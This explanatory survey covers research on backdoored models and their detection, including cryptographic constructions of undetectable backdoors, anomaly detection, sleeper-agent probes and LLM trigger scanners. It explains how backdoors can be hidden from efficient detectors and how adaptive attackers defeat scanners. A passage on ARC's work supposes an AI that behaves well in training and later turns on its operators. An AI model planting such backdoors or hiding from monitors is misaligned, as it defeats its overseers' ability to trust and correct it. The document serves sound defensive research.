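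### Why circuits are not efficiently defendable

Suppose the bank buys a program that picks about half of all applications for an audit. The program uses a secret key so that applicants can't predict its picks. The seller wants to reverse the decision on one application, x*, which the referee draws at random.

The seller picks a random key K, writes a circuit that computes the pseudorandom function for K, and obfuscates it to get the original function f. After seeing x*, the seller punctures K at x* and writes a second circuit. For x*, this circuit stores the opposite of the correct decision as a constant and outputs it. For every other input, it uses the punctured key. Obfuscating this circuit gives the backdoored function f*. The two functions differ only on the application x*, so with n features and a uniform distribution their disagreement rate is 2⁻ⁿ. All of this takes polynomial time,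 so both circuits have polynomial size.

The proof uses one more circuit, g, which the seller never delivers. It is the same as f* except that its stored constant is the correct decision, so g and f agree on every input. Christiano and colleagues then move from the honest case to the backdoored one in three steps, and an efficient detector can't detect any of them.

1. From (f, x) to (f, x*). The seller chose f before the referee drew x*, so x* is just another random input. The two pairs have exactly the same distribution. This step needs no cryptographic assumption, only the rule that the trigger is random.
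2. From (f, x*) to (g, x*). Here f and g are obfuscated versions of two circuits with the same outputs. The obfuscator's guarantee makes them indistinguishable, even to a detector that has x*.
3. From (g, x*) to (f*, x*). Only the stored constant changes, from the correct decision to its opposite. The rest of the circuit depends on the punctured key, which gives no usable information about that decision. The constant therefore looks like a coin toss, and so does its opposite. This step relies on one-way functions.

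The third step also requires the obfuscator to be efficient. If a detector could tell g from f*, a codebreaker with the punctured key could predict the missing output by storing a guess in the circuit, obfuscating the result and running the detector on it. With an efficient obfuscator, this would break the pseudorandom function in polynomial time.

If a detector rejects f on 3% of ordinary inputs, it must reject f* on about 3% of triggers, so it misses the other 97%. The two error rates average one half, so the detector wins half the time. More exactly, for any polynomial p, no polynomial-time detector can win with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n) once n is large enough. The proof averages over random keys, but the attacker in the game can pick a key on which the detector does no better than average.

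The attack needs both obfuscation and a pseudorandom function because each blocks a different defense. If f were the simple loan rule, obfuscation would hide the exception from anyone who read the program, but the bank could still learn the rule from random applications and notice that the learned rule denies what the program approves. If the seller used a pseudorandom function without obfuscation, learning would fail, but the bank could find the comparison with x* in the circuit.

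### What the theorem rules out

Any number that a defender can compute in polynomial time from a circuit and an input has almost the same distribution for f on ordinary inputs as for f* on its trigger. Examples include the share of random inputs that produce the rarest gate pattern and the score of a neural network trained to spot triggers. If the number is rarely small on ordinary inputs, it is rarely small on these triggers too, so no measurement can meet all three requirements of the tree proof for every polynomial-size circuit. The theorem still applies if the defender combines several measurements or rewrites the circuit first, because the result is another polynomial-time algorithm.

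The evidence is still in the circuit, but finding it takes too long. A defender with unlimited time could try every key, keep the one whose outputs match the program's on random inputs, and check whether the two also match on the suspect application. With 64-bit keys, this is as impractical as finding the loan program's trigger by random testing. The learning-and-voting detector would also work with unlimited time. There are fewer than 2 to the power of 42 million circuits with a million gates and 64 features, so their VC dimension is below 42 million. At a disagreement rate of 2⁻⁶⁴, the detector would lose fewer than one game in ten billion.

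The theorem needs some assumption about computational hardness, because proving it without one would also prove that P and NP differ. If P equaled NP, a defender could quickly find a small circuit that fits a set of random examples. That is enough for PAC learning, so circuits would be efficiently defendable.

### What the theorem leaves open

The attack works only if the model class contains obfuscated circuits. Small decision trees are too simple to be obfuscated this way, so the depth check is safe. The question of shallow circuits remains open. In the game, a detector that rejects every obfuscated program loses, because the original f is obfuscated too. A real bank could instead buy only small trees or other programs it can check.

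The theorem also assumes that the defender doesn't have the original key K. A bank with K could catch every trigger by computing the correct decision on the suspect application and comparing it with the program's output. The delivered program contains only the punctured key, in obfuscated form. Christiano and colleagues take this as a reason to study defenders who know more about how a model was produced, for example from its training record.

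### Backdoors that survive a full inspection

Static detection is even harder. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues requires only that one-way functions exist. Someone who has read the whole program still can't efficiently find a trigger without the secret key, and seeing some triggers doesn't help them make new ones.

Further training may not remove this backdoor either. The paper shows how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

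Their other backdoor, in the random numbers used for training, leaves no signature check for an inspector to find. It applies to a training method for networks with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws random directions, measures the input along each one and takes the cosine of the result. Training then sets only the weights that combine these cosines. A dishonest trainer draws the directions from a slightly different distribution. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's decision. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems on which much of modern cryptography relies, so the backdoor stays hidden from efficient inspectors even if the trainer reveals the random numbers.

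One weakness of this construction is that the secret vector is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. In most real networks, training also changes the hidden layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would still work in those networks. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently find small changes that fool the model more effectively than the backdoor does.

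Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a trainer can backdoor certain deep networks so that even an inspector with unlimited computing time has little chance of noticing. The result applies to networks that take discrete inputs, have a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input, and have later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

### Averaging over small changes at runtime

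A backdoor that survives inspection may still fail when someone uses it. If the attacker activates it by changing an input slightly, averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input can undo the effect. Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed this defense for a model h with outputs between −1 and 1. Let h̃(x) be the average of h(x + t), where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the n features. They proved two bounds:

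|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

error(h̃) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√n

The first bound holds for every model, including one that an attacker designed. If x and y are close together, their noisy copies cover almost the same region, so the two averages must be similar. The second bound limits the loss of accuracy. It assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the correct answer, though not necessarily the suspect model's output, changes by at most L per unit of distance.

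The averaging takes little compute, since about 1,060 runs are enough to estimate h̃ to within 0.1 with 99% probability, regardless of the number of features. But σ must be large to limit the attacker's effect on the output and small to keep the accuracy bound tight. If the attacker changes an input by a distance of 1 and the defender wants the output to move by at most 0.25, σ must be at least 15.4. With 10,000 features, the accuracy bound then allows an extra error of about 3,075 · L, so keeping it below 0.1 requires L to be under about 1/31,000. Few real tasks are likely to be that smooth. However, the defender can measure the averaged model's accuracy directly, and earlier experiments with several image classifiers suggest that the loss of accuracy is often much smaller than the bound allows.

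Alam and Saalmann describe a similar guarantee for yes/no outputs. The defender takes the majority answer over the noisy copies. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies get the same answer, no change of length less than 1.16 can alter the majority. If only 60% agree, the guarantee covers changes of length up to 0.13.

An attacker who knows σ can plan for larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the signature backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the attacker's change. Averaging also fails against the backdoored audit program, because its decisions on neighboring applications look like independent coin tosses and so contain no information about the correct decision on x*.

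### How hard it is to decide whether a trigger exists

The cryptographic results concern backdoors that someone has carefully hidden. Wurm's theorem is about arbitrary ReLU networks and triggers that force an output regardless of the other features. It requires each trigger value to come from a finite list, such as 0 and 1.

Suppose a network checks two conditions, "x₁ OR x₂" and "x₁ OR NOT x₂", and gives the attacker's output unless both hold. Setting x₁ to 0 is a trigger, because one condition then fails for either value of x₂, but setting x₁ to 1 is not, because both conditions then hold. Detection becomes difficult with hundreds of features, because there are too many patterns to try, and even for one pattern, the defender would have to show that no setting of the other features satisfies all the conditions. Wurm proved that detection is complete for Σ₂ᵖ by showing how to turn any logical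 problem of this form, which asks whether some pattern works for every setting of the other features, into a network.

Existing tools can certify that a network gives the same answer on every input in a range. A scanner could call such a tool on one candidate trigger after another. Wurm's theorem implies that no polynomial number of calls can settle every case, unless the hierarchy of complexity classes above NP collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt. Practical scanners must therefore use heuristics to find candidates, and may miss some.

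Many scanners let the trigger take any real value so they can search by gradient descent. It is an open question whether this version of the problem is equally hard, but allowing these values can produce false alarms. In Wurm's networks, a feature set to 1/2 counts as neither yes nor no, so it fails conditions that any actual input would satisfy. He suggests this may be why some scanners report triggers that nobody planted.

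His definition doesn't require an attacker either. In the honest loan rule, "insufficient income" leads to a denial whatever the other answers are, so it counts as a trigger for "deny". Even if a scanner found every trigger, the bank would still have to decide which ones were legitimate.

His worst-case result and the cryptographic ones don't imply each other. The cryptographic proofs show that an attacker can produce hard cases on purpose, assuming the underlying problems are hard.

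### Whether this matters for trained networks

These results may have little to do with networks from ordinary training. The circuit theorem needs an original function that cannot be learned from examples, so ordinary training could not produce it. Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise this way, and Kaneko's argument about poisoned labels supports a similar conclusion. Obfuscation in language models has the same limitation. Bogdanov and colleagues discuss a 2024 construction that hides backdoors in these models, but it requires even the clean models to contain obfuscated circuits. The networks in Wurm's proof encode logical puzzles, which is also far from what training normally produces.

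The other reading is that a network can be unreadable without any cryptography. The circuit theorem describes an attack that defeats every efficient detector, but a real backdoor only has to get past the detector in use. Read's formula gets past the gate check with a few ANDs and ORs. Ordinary training does nothing to make a network easy to read, and researchers are still learning how to reverse engineer existing networks. Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in this informal sense. Bogdanov and colleagues add that a random projection, a common building block of machine learning, contains problems as hard as those in cryptography without being designed to.

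The first reading is convincing about the specific constructions, because training is very unlikely to reproduce them. But this doesn't show that trained networks are easy to defend, since the failure of one attack on them is no evidence that a particular check works. A provable defense for networks would have to use some property that training gives them and that obfuscated circuits lack. Christiano and colleagues hope to find this property in the mechanisms that a trigger activates, but they don't define it.

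## Flagging unusual internal computation in neural networks

A defender can try to describe how a neural network normally produces its outputs, and flag any input on which this description fails. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It is an informal counterpart of the depth check, which doesn't apply to neural networks because they have no leaves. Instead of an unusually long path, the defender looks for unusual internal activity. No theorem shows that this works, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

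### The diamond in the vault

In 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explained the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Several cameras film the diamond, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In every training example where the diamond stays on camera, it also stays in the vault. Later, a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, or tampers with the cameras. A good model predicts the same pictures as before, so its output doesn't reveal the theft.

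The way a model predicts camera images might reveal that a robber has swapped a diamond for a fake that looks the same. When cameras at different angles show the diamond in the same place for an hour, their images form a very specific pattern, and something in the model's weights must lead it to predict that pattern. Suppose the model normally does this by simulating light that reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. During the swap the arrangement isn't stable, and the images stay the same only because the robber chose a matching fake. The normal explanation no longer covers the prediction, so a detector should raise the alarm. ARC suggests using this as a definition, so that the diamond counts as not stolen if it stays on camera for the normal reason.

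In the general version, a function f gives a number, such as how safe the diamond appears to be, which varies around its average E[f] on a set of trusted inputs. Given a new input x*, the detector has to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on trusted inputs. This differs from screening for odd-looking applications, which does no better than chance in ARC's game, because a model may process an ordinary input abnormally or an odd one normally.

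ARC proposed backdoors as a clean test because the researcher knows that two mechanisms are at work and can check whether a detector distinguishes them. The post also lists more natural cases, such as a language model writing a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model may do this either because it lacks the fact or because it has the fact but represents the character as ignorant of it.

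### Learning what is normal from examples

ARC wanted an explanation in terms of the model's weights, but it had no adequate definition of "explanation". Experimenters use statistics instead, usually in these steps:

1. Collect trusted inputs, on which the defender is confident that the model behaves properly.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. Some detectors record attributions instead, which estimate how much each component contributed to the output.
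3. Fit a statistical model to these records.
4. Run the model on the suspect input and score how far its activations lie from the fitted model.
5. Flag the input if the score is above a threshold, chosen so that only a tolerable share of held-out trusted inputs exceeds it.

A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the list of activations on the suspect input and μ is their average on trusted inputs. The covariance matrix Σ measures how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

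Suppose the defender records two neurons. On trusted inputs, both have an average of 5 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If the suspect input moves them away from their averages by a and b, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²)/0.36.

An input with activations (7, 7) has a = b = 2, so D² is about 4.4 and D is about 2.1. An input with activations (7, 3) has a = 2 and b = −2, so D² is 40 and D is about 6.3. Each neuron is equally far from its average in both cases, but the second input breaks the usual pattern between them.

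If the trusted activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the fraction of ordinary inputs scoring above D is exp(−D²/2). A false-alarm rate of 1% then requires a threshold of 3.03. The detector passes the first input, since about 11% of ordinary inputs score higher, and flags the second, since only about two in a billion do. Real activations don't follow a bell curve this closely, so the defender sets the threshold from held-out inputs. With 10,000 of them, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is roughly the 100th-highest score.

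### How this falls short of the depth check

The depth check works because long paths are rare, an input with the trigger has to follow one, and counting the tests on a path is fast. Speed is the only one of these properties that an anomaly detector clearly shares.

In a tree, the length of a path shows how rare it is, even if the bank has never seen an input that follows it. A defender who learns from examples can't infer rarity this way. If none of 10,000 trusted inputs scores above the threshold, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in 10,000 ordinary inputs do. This bound also requires the inputs in daily use to come from the same distribution as the trusted ones.

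These statistics are harder to estimate for large models. Each layer of Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, outputs 4,096 activations for every token, or piece of text, so the covariance matrix Σ for one layer has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the defender has fewer trusted inputs than the layer has activations, Σ has no inverse, and the defender must simplify it or ignore the directions in which the trusted inputs never varied.

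No argument like the one for trees shows that a trigger must produce a large Mahalanobis distance, and an attacker can train a model so that its activations on triggers look normal.

ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic approach never assumes that behavior you haven't observed resembles behavior you have. The rule applies to a model's components as well as to the whole, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, you can't assume they are correlated in general. An anomaly detector that uses a covariance matrix estimated from trusted inputs relies on such assumptions. It is therefore only partly mechanistic, since it uses the internal computation on the suspect input but compares it with the model's behavior on other inputs.

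### Models with a quirk

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many such detectors on models with two modes of answering. The models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other topics. They learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. The setup comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which had already used the Mahalanobis distance to detect Bob's mode.

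A detector could do well on this task by recognizing the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each mode and tested the detectors on names that hadn't appeared in the trusted set. That set contained only easy questions in Alice's mode, while the test used hard questions in both modes, so the detectors had to treat hard questions as normal without having seen any. Detection was harder on most tasks with the extra names, which suggests that detectors in the original setup had relied partly on the name.

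The results are in AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance on activations reached 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. A baseline that used only outputs rephrased the question and measured how much the answer shifted. It reached 0.506 for Mistral, so the activations contained information that the baseline missed.

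Performance varied greatly between tasks. These are averages over the different detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned the quirk for both populations and sentiment, so there was an anomaly to find. More elaborate scores didn't help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.99 with those of a detector that counted newly active features. Attribution-based detectors gave less similar results and sometimes beat chance where activation-based detectors failed, but they were worse overall, and simply combining the two kinds didn't improve results.

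AUROC doesn't measure how many anomalies a detector catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. If the scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.816 means a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches only about 15% of anomalies. A bank using this detector would miss most triggers and get 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 ordinary applications.

It is also unclear what the detectors responded to. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree and 0.790 where they differ, so it recognized Bob's mode at least as well when the answer was right. A detector of unusual mechanisms should do this, but so would a detector that only recognizes a certain kind of name.

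### Probes for sleeper agents

If the defender has some idea of what the misbehavior is, a simpler method may be enough. In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on sleeper agents, language models that its researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger is present. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The researchers set the weights to distinguish between paired texts in which someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, with the answer yes in one text and no in the other. They didn't need any examples of the trigger or of the actual misbehavior.

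Such probes predicted the sleeper agents' misbehavior with an AUROC above 0.99. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83% of triggers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 58% at 0.1%. The probe needs only the activations that the model already computes during a normal run, plus a few runs in advance to set its weights.

The method worked less well on quirky models. Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and it reached an average AUROC of only 0.642 for Mistral. Bob's answers follow a faulty rule and involve no deliberate harm, so the probe may have had no general "this is wrong" signal to detect. The sleeper agents may have been easy to detect because their developers trained them to do something plainly hostile.

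### Comparing activations with a relearned model

The learning-and-voting detector compares the suspect program's output with that of a relearned substitute. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare activations instead. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal computation without the backdoor. A new prompt's score is the difference between the two models' activations, summed over the layers.

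The tests covered eight backdoored language models with about seven billion parameters each. On prompts with the trigger, the average score was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, only 5% of them are more than 1.645 standard deviations above average, so all eight backdoors stood out clearly. The method gave a weaker signal for political censorship in two Chinese models. In one of them, DeepSeek 7B, the main score for prompts on sensitive topics stayed below this 5% cutoff.

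Prompts that resemble the trigger also tend to score high. One model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quote from Voldemort, and ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above average. In six of the eight models, near misses scored above the 5% cutoff on average. This helps an auditor search for an unknown trigger, because a general collection of prompts probably contains something close to it. But for someone checking inputs while the model is in use, each of these prompts would be a false alarm.

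Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method, though only on the Harry Potter model. They concluded that such an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. In one version, the related prompts dropped from first to 31st place among 518 groups, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers. That success rate may be high enough for some attackers, such as someone who sells loan approvals.

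This method examines the suspect model's internal computation on the suspect prompt, but its baseline for normal computation comes only from running the same model on other prompts. Like the voting detector, it must also be trained again for each suspect model.

### Triggers that use the model's normal machinery

Anomaly detection works only if the trigger causes unusual computation inside the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that much of the computation can be familiar. They studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers had planted harmless triggers that switch the output to another language. To find the components involved, they copied activations from one run into another and measured the effect on the output. They then compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions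 in a text) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language in general. The reported overlap corresponds to between three and six shared heads out of ten. They concluded that the triggers take over existing language components rather than form new circuits.

Part of the computation between trigger and output is still distinctive. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a nine-token Latin trigger through the eight-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Attention heads combine the nine tokens within the first 10% to 20% of the layers, a step that ordinary English text does not require. Language probes then continue to classify the text as English until late in the network, even though the model is about to write French. A detector that monitors the model's language would therefore miss the switch until those late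 layers.

Detection also depends on the choice of trusted inputs. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They found that adding the trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. If the trusted set consists of harmless requests, a harmful request could therefore look more normal with the trigger than without it.

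Finer measurements can still detect triggers. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports features that almost perfectly separate prompts with a language-switching trigger from other prompts. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. Many of the features also had little influence on the output. Switching off the ones in the attention and feed-forward components rarely stopped the model from changing language. A detector can use such a feature as a warning sign, but ARC's version of anomaly detection requires an explanation of why the model produced its output, which the feature doesn't provide.

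### Scanning a language model for its trigger

Despite discouraging theoretical results on static detection, several groups have built scanners that search a language model for its trigger. The Microsoft scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize poisoned training examples. When prompted with only the marker that opens a user's turn, these models often output such examples in full, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings, looks for strings that recur, and tests them as possible triggers.

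The scanner ranks candidate triggers by three signs. When a real trigger is present, the other tokens in the prompt attend little to it, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs strongly from the usual one. Only the attention pattern requires access to the model's internals, since the leaked examples and the other two signs come from running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. However, the scanner depends on memorization, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorized poison in a backdoored model they had trained.

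In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models, based on six models of one billion to 70 billion parameters. They let the defender know the attacker's goal, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. Without this knowledge, they argue, a scanner would find too many harmless triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a normal model answer in Spanish, which is mechanistically much like a backdoor.

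Even with this help, finding the trigger was difficult. They first looked at the refusal direction, a pattern of activations associated with declining a request. In four of the six models, its strength was almost the same in the backdoored versions as in the clean one, so it didn't work as a detector. They also tested thousands of candidate tokens by adding them to harmful requests. This often found single-token triggers, but many unrelated tokens also made the models comply, and for one model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

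An automated search for prompts that break a model's refusals found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A method that also measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. This was a clear improvement, but the method still failed more than half the time on backdoors that Hughes and colleagues describe as naive. When Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers from model internals, they also assumed that the defender knows the backdoored behavior.

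Khilar's scanner compares the weights of a suspect model with those of the public model it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, it multiplies the public model's internal representation of the token by the change in the weights and measures the length of the result. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the model processes that token in particular.

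These raw values are nearly useless on their own, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The scanner also computes them for at least five clean fine-tuned models, then ranks tokens by how many standard deviations the suspect model's value lies above the clean average. In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The scanner ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

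The scanner ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, and an improved version flagged none of six clean models. Both samples are small, and with no false alarms in six models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The models were also small, with fewer than half a billion parameters. An attacker who knew the scanner's formula defeated it without weakening the backdoor. Restoring the original values of all the weights that the scanner reads left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the scanner had found a trace of the trigger, but at least part of the mechanism must have been in weights it doesn't read.

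*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for image classifiers that feeds random numbers directly into the network's last block, which turns internal features into a class label. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region that leads to the attacker's chosen label, so this label comes up too often. Over more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, the scanner caught 99.03% of the backdoored ones and flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, in about 13 milliseconds per model. It needs access to the inside of the network but treats the last block as a black box, relying on sampled outputs.

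Even at these error rates, most of the scanner's alarms would be false on a public website where backdoors are rare. If 100 of 100,000 models had a backdoor, the scanner would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 2,100 clean models.

### Removing one trigger can leave others working

A defender who finds a trigger can train the model to ignore it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) showed that this may not remove the backdoor. They planted backdoors in image classifiers and measured how the trigger shifts the model's internal features. Then they searched for other small changes to an image that shift the features in the same direction.

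On a standard set of images with ten classes, one published method for repairing backdoored models reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, where 10% is chance, but the new triggers still worked on 74% to 87% of images. After a second published repair method, the original trigger succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and the new ones 63% to 85%. The better evidence that the backdoor survived is that the new triggers used the same internal direction as the original. The success rates alone don't prove it, because small, carefully chosen changes can fool most image classifiers, with or without a backdoor.

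Backdoors in language models also respond to more than one trigger. The Microsoft researchers found that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time. Li and colleagues got harmful answers with trigger words they hadn't used in training. This makes scanning easier, because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. It also means a bank can't rely on blocking the one trigger it knows. A runtime detector that recognizes the internal route the triggers share might also catch those the bank doesn't know.

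### Whether "the normal reason" can be made precise

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can draw the line between normal and abnormal reasons in the right place. Suppose nanobots never appear in the trusted examples. A robber sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond stays, but for a reason that no trusted example covers. Matolcsi doubts that a detector could flag camera tampering without also flagging this rescue. He expects frequent false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings a new type of drill. Others at ARC agreed that there would be some, but expected them only in more outlandish situations. There is no algorithm to test, so neither side can show that it is right.

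ARC's proposed solution relies on tampering being fragile. Deleting half of a plan to fake the pictures may leave one camera showing the diamond while another shows an empty vault. If the actions honestly protect the diamond, the cameras will still agree after half of them are deleted, though they may all show an empty vault. A defender could therefore check whether the model predicts contradictory pictures for any subset of the AI's actions.

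Matolcsi considers this a clever idea with several gaps. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of that plan might fail without producing any contradiction. ARC hoped to handle such cases by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, but he never understood how this would work. For example, if the explanation for an honest success includes the fact that gravity is constant, it isn't clear what the cameras should show once that fact is deleted. The check could also flag an honest AI. If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI defends all of them, deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras under the robber's control, and the pictures contradict each other. ARC acknowledged this last problem and had no solution.

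Matolcsi also doubts that anomaly detection would catch an AI that behaves well in training and turns on its operators later, because it may do both for the same reason, to gain power. ARC suggested a possible answer in a 2022 post. In training, the AI's outputs vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it turns on its operators, that decision changes, so a different mechanism produces the output. Whether this counts as a new reason depends on how finely one describes the mechanism, and ARC has no rule for choosing the level of detail. Matolcsi adds that the AI may already have taken small, unnoticed steps against its operators during training, in which case the trusted examples aren't clean.

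ARC has also worked on an easier problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. An anomaly is any input on which a fast, untrusted model would answer differently. This makes the question precise, but the detector has to be as fast as the untrusted model, so it can't run the trusted one. ARC's rough plan was to find parts of the two models that do the same job. Matolcsi gives a counterexample from chess, where the trusted model could be a search through all possible continuations and the untrusted one a neural network that plays very well. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps of the search.

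In a 2026 post on its research program, ARC conceded much of this. According to the post, nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Its writer can't explain how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC now lists anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan and has largely set it aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

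## Estimating how rare a computation is without sampling

The depth check needs no sampling, because the number of features tested on an input's path through the decision tree gives the share of inputs that reach the same leaf. A neural network has no such path, and an anomaly detector can only estimate rarity from a sample of trusted inputs. A depth check for networks would need a way to calculate from the weights how rare a computation is.

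### Deducing a frequency

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. A program flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one input where all three hold. Someone who knows that they are independent can instead estimate the three frequencies separately and multiply them. A rough estimate takes about 3 million runs in all, which would give only about one hit per condition. With 300 million runs, each frequency would be accurate to about 10% and the product to about 17%.

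The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true frequency would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. In the loan program's tree, the conditions are independent because the features are. In a network, an estimator would have to determine from the weights which internal events are independent.

ARC loosely calls an estimator mechanistic if it deduces a model's average output from the model's structure, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like those already seen. For example, suppose a rough analysis of a function with n yes/no features suggests that its average output is 0, but the function outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. A sampling estimate would be 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the tests give no structural reason to change the estimate for the other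 inputs. If the function always outputs 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, but a mechanistic estimator can't produce an estimate of 1 without that explanation.

A rough analysis can go wrong even on a tiny formula. In (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), each bracket is 1 on a quarter of inputs, so an estimate that treats the brackets as independent gives 1/16 for the whole formula. The correct answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets. An explanation of the formula would include this shared feature.

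### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a model's output over N random runs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well with about the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

In the average-case form of the principle, the estimator receives only the model's weights, which are random. Its error has to match that of sampling on average over such models, but not on every model.

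Trained models need a stronger form, because their weights may contain structure that no fast estimator could find by itself. The estimator also receives advice, a description of this structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights. The advice doesn't have to make sense to people, because an algorithm reads it. To prevent the advice from stating the answer, ARC gives the model an additional random input that the advice can't depend on, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over that input. In a version called "train and explain", a second algorithm must produce the advice while the model trains, in time comparable to the training.

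ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that any discrepancy too large to be chance must have a structural cause. Suppose a rough analysis of a circuit with 100 features gives an average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The cause might be gates that share inputs, which could be listed in the advice. Or the output might depend on only ten features and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice would then be a list of the ten features, and the estimator would try every combination.

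With time for only 512 runs, it would check half of the combinations and guess 1/2 for the rest. If the outputs look like coin tosses, the expected squared error is 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random runs. The improvement over sampling is not dramatic, so ARC's general conjecture requires only matching sampling's error.

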